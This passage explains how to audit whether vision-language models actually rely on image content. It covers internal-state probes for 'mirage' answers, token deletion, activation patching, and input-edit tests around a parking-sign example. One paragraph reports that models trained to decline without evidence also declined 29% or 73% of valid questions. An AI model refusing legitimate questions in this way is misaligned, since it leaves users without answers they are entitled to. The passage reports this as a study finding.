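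A model that answers correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model was ignoring the image in the internal states of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They labelled a response a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and a non-mirage if it declined to answer without the image. On radiology questions, linear probes on the states recorded with the image present could tell the two apart up to 75% of the time in Ovis and 72% in Qwen, where guessing gives 50%.

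Accuracy rose to about 97% when the probe used the difference between the model's internal states with and without the image. But in the run without the image, one group had answered and the other had declined, so the probe may have detected only whether the model answered. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that some mirages come from clues in the text and others from a false internal picture. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not change the internal states to see whether the answers changed.

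A model may still need visual information even if damaging the image lowers its accuracy only slightly. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that randomly deleting three-quarters of the image tokens lowered accuracy on POPE by only about 3%, but the remaining quarter may still be enough to recognise an object such as a chair.

Training a model to decline when it lacks evidence can also make it decline valid questions. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), one trained model declined 29% of valid questions. A prompt-based method almost eliminated mirages but declined 73% of valid questions.

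### Three mistaken inferences

Low attention to the image at one layer doesn't mean the model ignored it. Another layer or head may have attended to it, or the question tokens may already hold the visual information, as Salazar and colleagues found in Qwen3-VL-4B.

A model can stay accurate when a route is blocked even if it normally uses that route. It may have a backup, as Qwen3-VL-4B does when it names shapes. Models can also tolerate damage within a layer. When Mann and colleagues disabled about half the dimensions of one layer's internal state in PaliGemma-3B, the model's accuracy fell only from 97% to 96%.

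A layer chosen on easy questions may not work on hard ones. The best layer varied widely even among Sun and colleagues' questions about single objects, which supports choosing a layer for each question, as LASER does. Liu and colleagues found that the pattern across layers was stable over four datasets, but all four involved reading text, so this doesn't show that a layer chosen for recognising objects would work for reading.

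### A sounder check

A better check combines several kinds of evidence. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the answer "no" to the parking question depends on the sign. The table lists tests that would help, the result to expect from each if the answer does depend on the sign, and an explanation that each test would not rule out.

| Test | Expected result | Remaining explanation |
|---|---|---|
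| Make heat maps at several layers | The sign stands out at some of them | The sign attracts attention whatever the question |
| Ask "What colour is the car?" about the same image | Attention moves from the sign to the car | The attention has no effect on the answer |
| Edit the sign so that it allows Sunday parking | The answer changes to "yes" | Any edit to the image would change the answer |
| Change the colour of the car instead | The answer stays "no" | The test can't show which layers used the sign |
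| From a chosen layer onward, replace the sign's image tokens with those from the edited image | The answer changes to "yes" if the model still needs to read the sign there | The mismatch between old and new information disrupts the model |

The two edits are most useful together. A model that ignores the image would pass the car test but fail the sign test, while a model sensitive to any change might fail the car test but pass the sign test. Osaka and colleagues used the same contrast when they swapped images during reasoning.

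Editing the sign is usually more informative than covering it, because the auditor knows what new answer to expect. With the sign covered, the model could still answer "no" because a second sign shows the same hours or because it guesses. The auditor should also ask the question with no image. If the model still answers "no" without mentioning that the image is missing, its original answer is weak evidence that it read the sign.

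The token replacement is a form of activation patching, and it shows at which layers the model uses the image. If replacing the tokens from layer 14 onward changes the answer but replacing them from layer 24 onward doesn't, the answer no longer depends on reading the sign directly by layer 24. To check that the replacement isn't changing the answer simply by disrupting the model, the auditor can make the same replacement with tokens from the image in which only the car has changed. The answer should stay "no".

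To judge a model, the auditor would need to repeat the tests on many questions like those the model will face, including ones it gets wrong. An answer can depend on the right part of the image and still be wrong, so accuracy needs a separate test.

### What outsiders can test on closed models

Outsiders can't run the internal tests on closed models, because the companies share outputs but not attention weights or internal states. Liu and colleagues note that, for this reason, VEA may not work on such models. The developers could run the tests, but outsiders couldn't check the results directly.

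An outsider can still test the model by changing only the input: editing the sign, changing the car, asking a different question or leaving out the image. *AnswerMap* needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer, and the paper includes maps made with OpenAI's GPT-6-sol through its API. These tests can show whether an answer depends on the sign, but not at which layer the model used it.
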